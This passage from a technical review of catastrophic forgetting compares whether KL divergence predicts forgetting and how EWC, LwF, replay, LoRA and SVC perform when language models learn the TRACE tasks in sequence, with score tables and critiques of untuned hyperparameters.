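LwF assumes that a network will keep its old abilities if it gives the same answers as before on the new inputs. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) made this idea measurable. They claimed that the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task predicts how much the model forgets.

They pretrained a small network to tell even from odd handwritten digits and to recognise items of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit. Across many runs, they measured how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained, where 1 is a perfect fit.

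| Quantity | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Squared weight change, scaled by the Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Total absolute weight change | 0.34 |

The second row is close to EWC's penalty, with the Fisher measured on the old task's inputs. In this test, the quantity LwF restrains tracked forgetting much better than the one EWC restrains.

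Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether training on labels close to the network's own predictions reduces forgetting. Suppose any even digit is a correct label for an image of a 4, and the network gives the image probabilities of 0.5 for "4", 0.1 for "2", and 0.4 for the odd digits together. Always labeling it "0" would be correct but far from these predictions. The closest correct labels in KL divergence are "4" five times in six and "2" once in six. When the researchers fine-tuned on the closest correct labels, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. They argue that reinforcement learning forgets little because it only reweights answers the model already gives, and so ends at a solution near its starting point.

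This account fits large models less well. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in their language-model runs. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across all its models, methods and datasets, which means the KL divergence explained only about 27% of the variation. Padmanabhan and colleagues computed eight correlations, one for each combination of two models, two document collections and two old skills. Five were positive, between 0.22 and 0.54, and three were negative, between −0.40 and −0.55. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link for models trained by an evolutionary search over weights and none for models trained with GRPO.

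For Qwen3, smaller changes in predictions on mathematics did not mean less forgetting. Distillation from the larger model changed those predictions about six times less than reinforcement learning did, but only distillation lost accuracy on other tasks. Xu and colleagues found that changes in predictions on other text followed forgetting more consistently, partly because they measured those changes on the same tasks they used to measure forgetting. EWC tries to approximate these changes on other text from old data.

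So a small change on the new task's inputs is a helpful sign when nothing is forcing it to be small. When training penalizes that change, the network can keep it small and still forget the old task, as the earlier network with two features did.

### EWC and LwF on the same tasks

*Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses both methods as baselines on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models learned the eight tasks of the 2023 benchmark TRACE one after another, with 1,000 training examples per task. The tasks include judging opinions in Chinese posts, classifying central-bank statements, summarising meetings, simplifying German news, completing Python code and solving arithmetic problems.

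The table shows the score on the GSM8K word problems, which were not part of the training, and then the final average score on the eight tasks. All figures are averages over three task orders.

| Method | Llama 3 | Mistral | Gemma 2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.4 / 29.7 | 1.4 / 17.3 | 4.2 / 34.3 | 21.6 / 48.3 |
| EWC | 4.0 / 34.7 | 1.7 / 18.4 | 3.9 / 38.1 | 21.5 / 47.8 |
| LwF | 2.8 / 29.0 | 0.3 / 12.0 | 3.0 / 26.2 | 27.5 / 36.1 |
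| Replay | 3.3 / 42.6 | 1.0 / 27.7 | 2.4 / 41.0 | 20.2 / 50.1 |
| LoRA | 34.1 / 40.8 | 21.0 / 44.2 | 44.6 / 51.2 | 70.9 / 47.8 |
| SVC | 50.0 / 49.8 | 37.1 / 47.3 | 74.9 / 53.7 | 71.2 / 57.2 |

Averaged over the four models and eight tasks, EWC scores 34.7 and LwF 25.8, compared with 32.4 for fine-tuning and 52.0 for SVC, the researchers' own method. Taken at face value, these averages mean that EWC barely improves on fine-tuning and LwF does worse.

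The EWC result is very weak evidence about EWC itself. Wang and colleagues set the penalty strength to 0.5 in a formula without the usual factor of ½, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 1$ in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' version, and they report no search for a better value. EWC had begun to help BERT only at 10⁵, and Gemma 2 had needed about 10⁶ to keep its GSM8K score. A penalty this weak should have almost no effect, and on GSM8K, EWC scored within 0.6 points of fine-tuning for all four models. On the eight tasks, EWC beat fine-tuning by 17 points in one task order on Llama and lost to it by 6 in another, which looks more like variation between runs than protection. Tuning the penalty might not have helped, though, because Wiest's EWC also did no better than fine-tuning on three TRACE tasks.

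LwF's weight of 0.5 and temperature of 2 were also set without a search, but they were strong enough to change the outcome. The published figures imply that Qwen3.5 averaged 44.1 on each task immediately after learning it with LwF, and 53.1 with fine-tuning. Weaker learning is expected from the conflict in the shared vocabulary, because the old model's guess at a one-word stance label is seldom right. But the LwF model also lost more on its earlier tasks, an average of 9.1 points against 5.5 with fine-tuning. The changing teacher may have contributed, since by the eighth task it had been through seven rounds of training.

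Much of the gap between EWC or LwF and the best methods comes from how much of the model was trained. Wang and colleagues trained every weight for fine-tuning, EWC and LwF, but only small added matrices for LoRA. Plain LoRA, with no protection against forgetting, kept far more of the arithmetic than EWC or LwF did. The number of matrices LoRA is applied to can also matter a great deal. When the researchers extended one LoRA variant from two matrices per layer to all of them, its GSM8K score on Llama dropped from 39.4% to 3.6%, though another variant lost only four points. Adding EWC or distillation to LoRA would have given a fairer comparison with LoRA and SVC, but the study tested neither combination.

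SVC uses an idea related to LwF. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, and lets training turn only some of the directions. To choose them, it estimates how much turning each one would change the layer's output on 30,000 general examples, two thirds web text and one third Python code. These examples stand in for the old data, and the method needs them only to compute a summary matrix of the layer's inputs. The estimate is informative, since Llama's GSM8K score ended at 2.7% when training turned the directions with the largest predicted change, compared with 44.1% for the middle group and 51.4% for the smallest.

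None of these studies tuned both EWC and distillation on the same language model, so their results can only be compared loosely. On TinyLlama, EWC with importances from general documents prevented about 60% of the drop in general ability. Re-invocation, which distils on general prompts, restored 45% to 81% of the lost ability on a model six times as large. Both methods relied on text that resembles what the model did before, which a user without the old data has to find. EWC needs this text only once, before training starts, but distillation has to run the teacher on it throughout the training that protects the old abilities.
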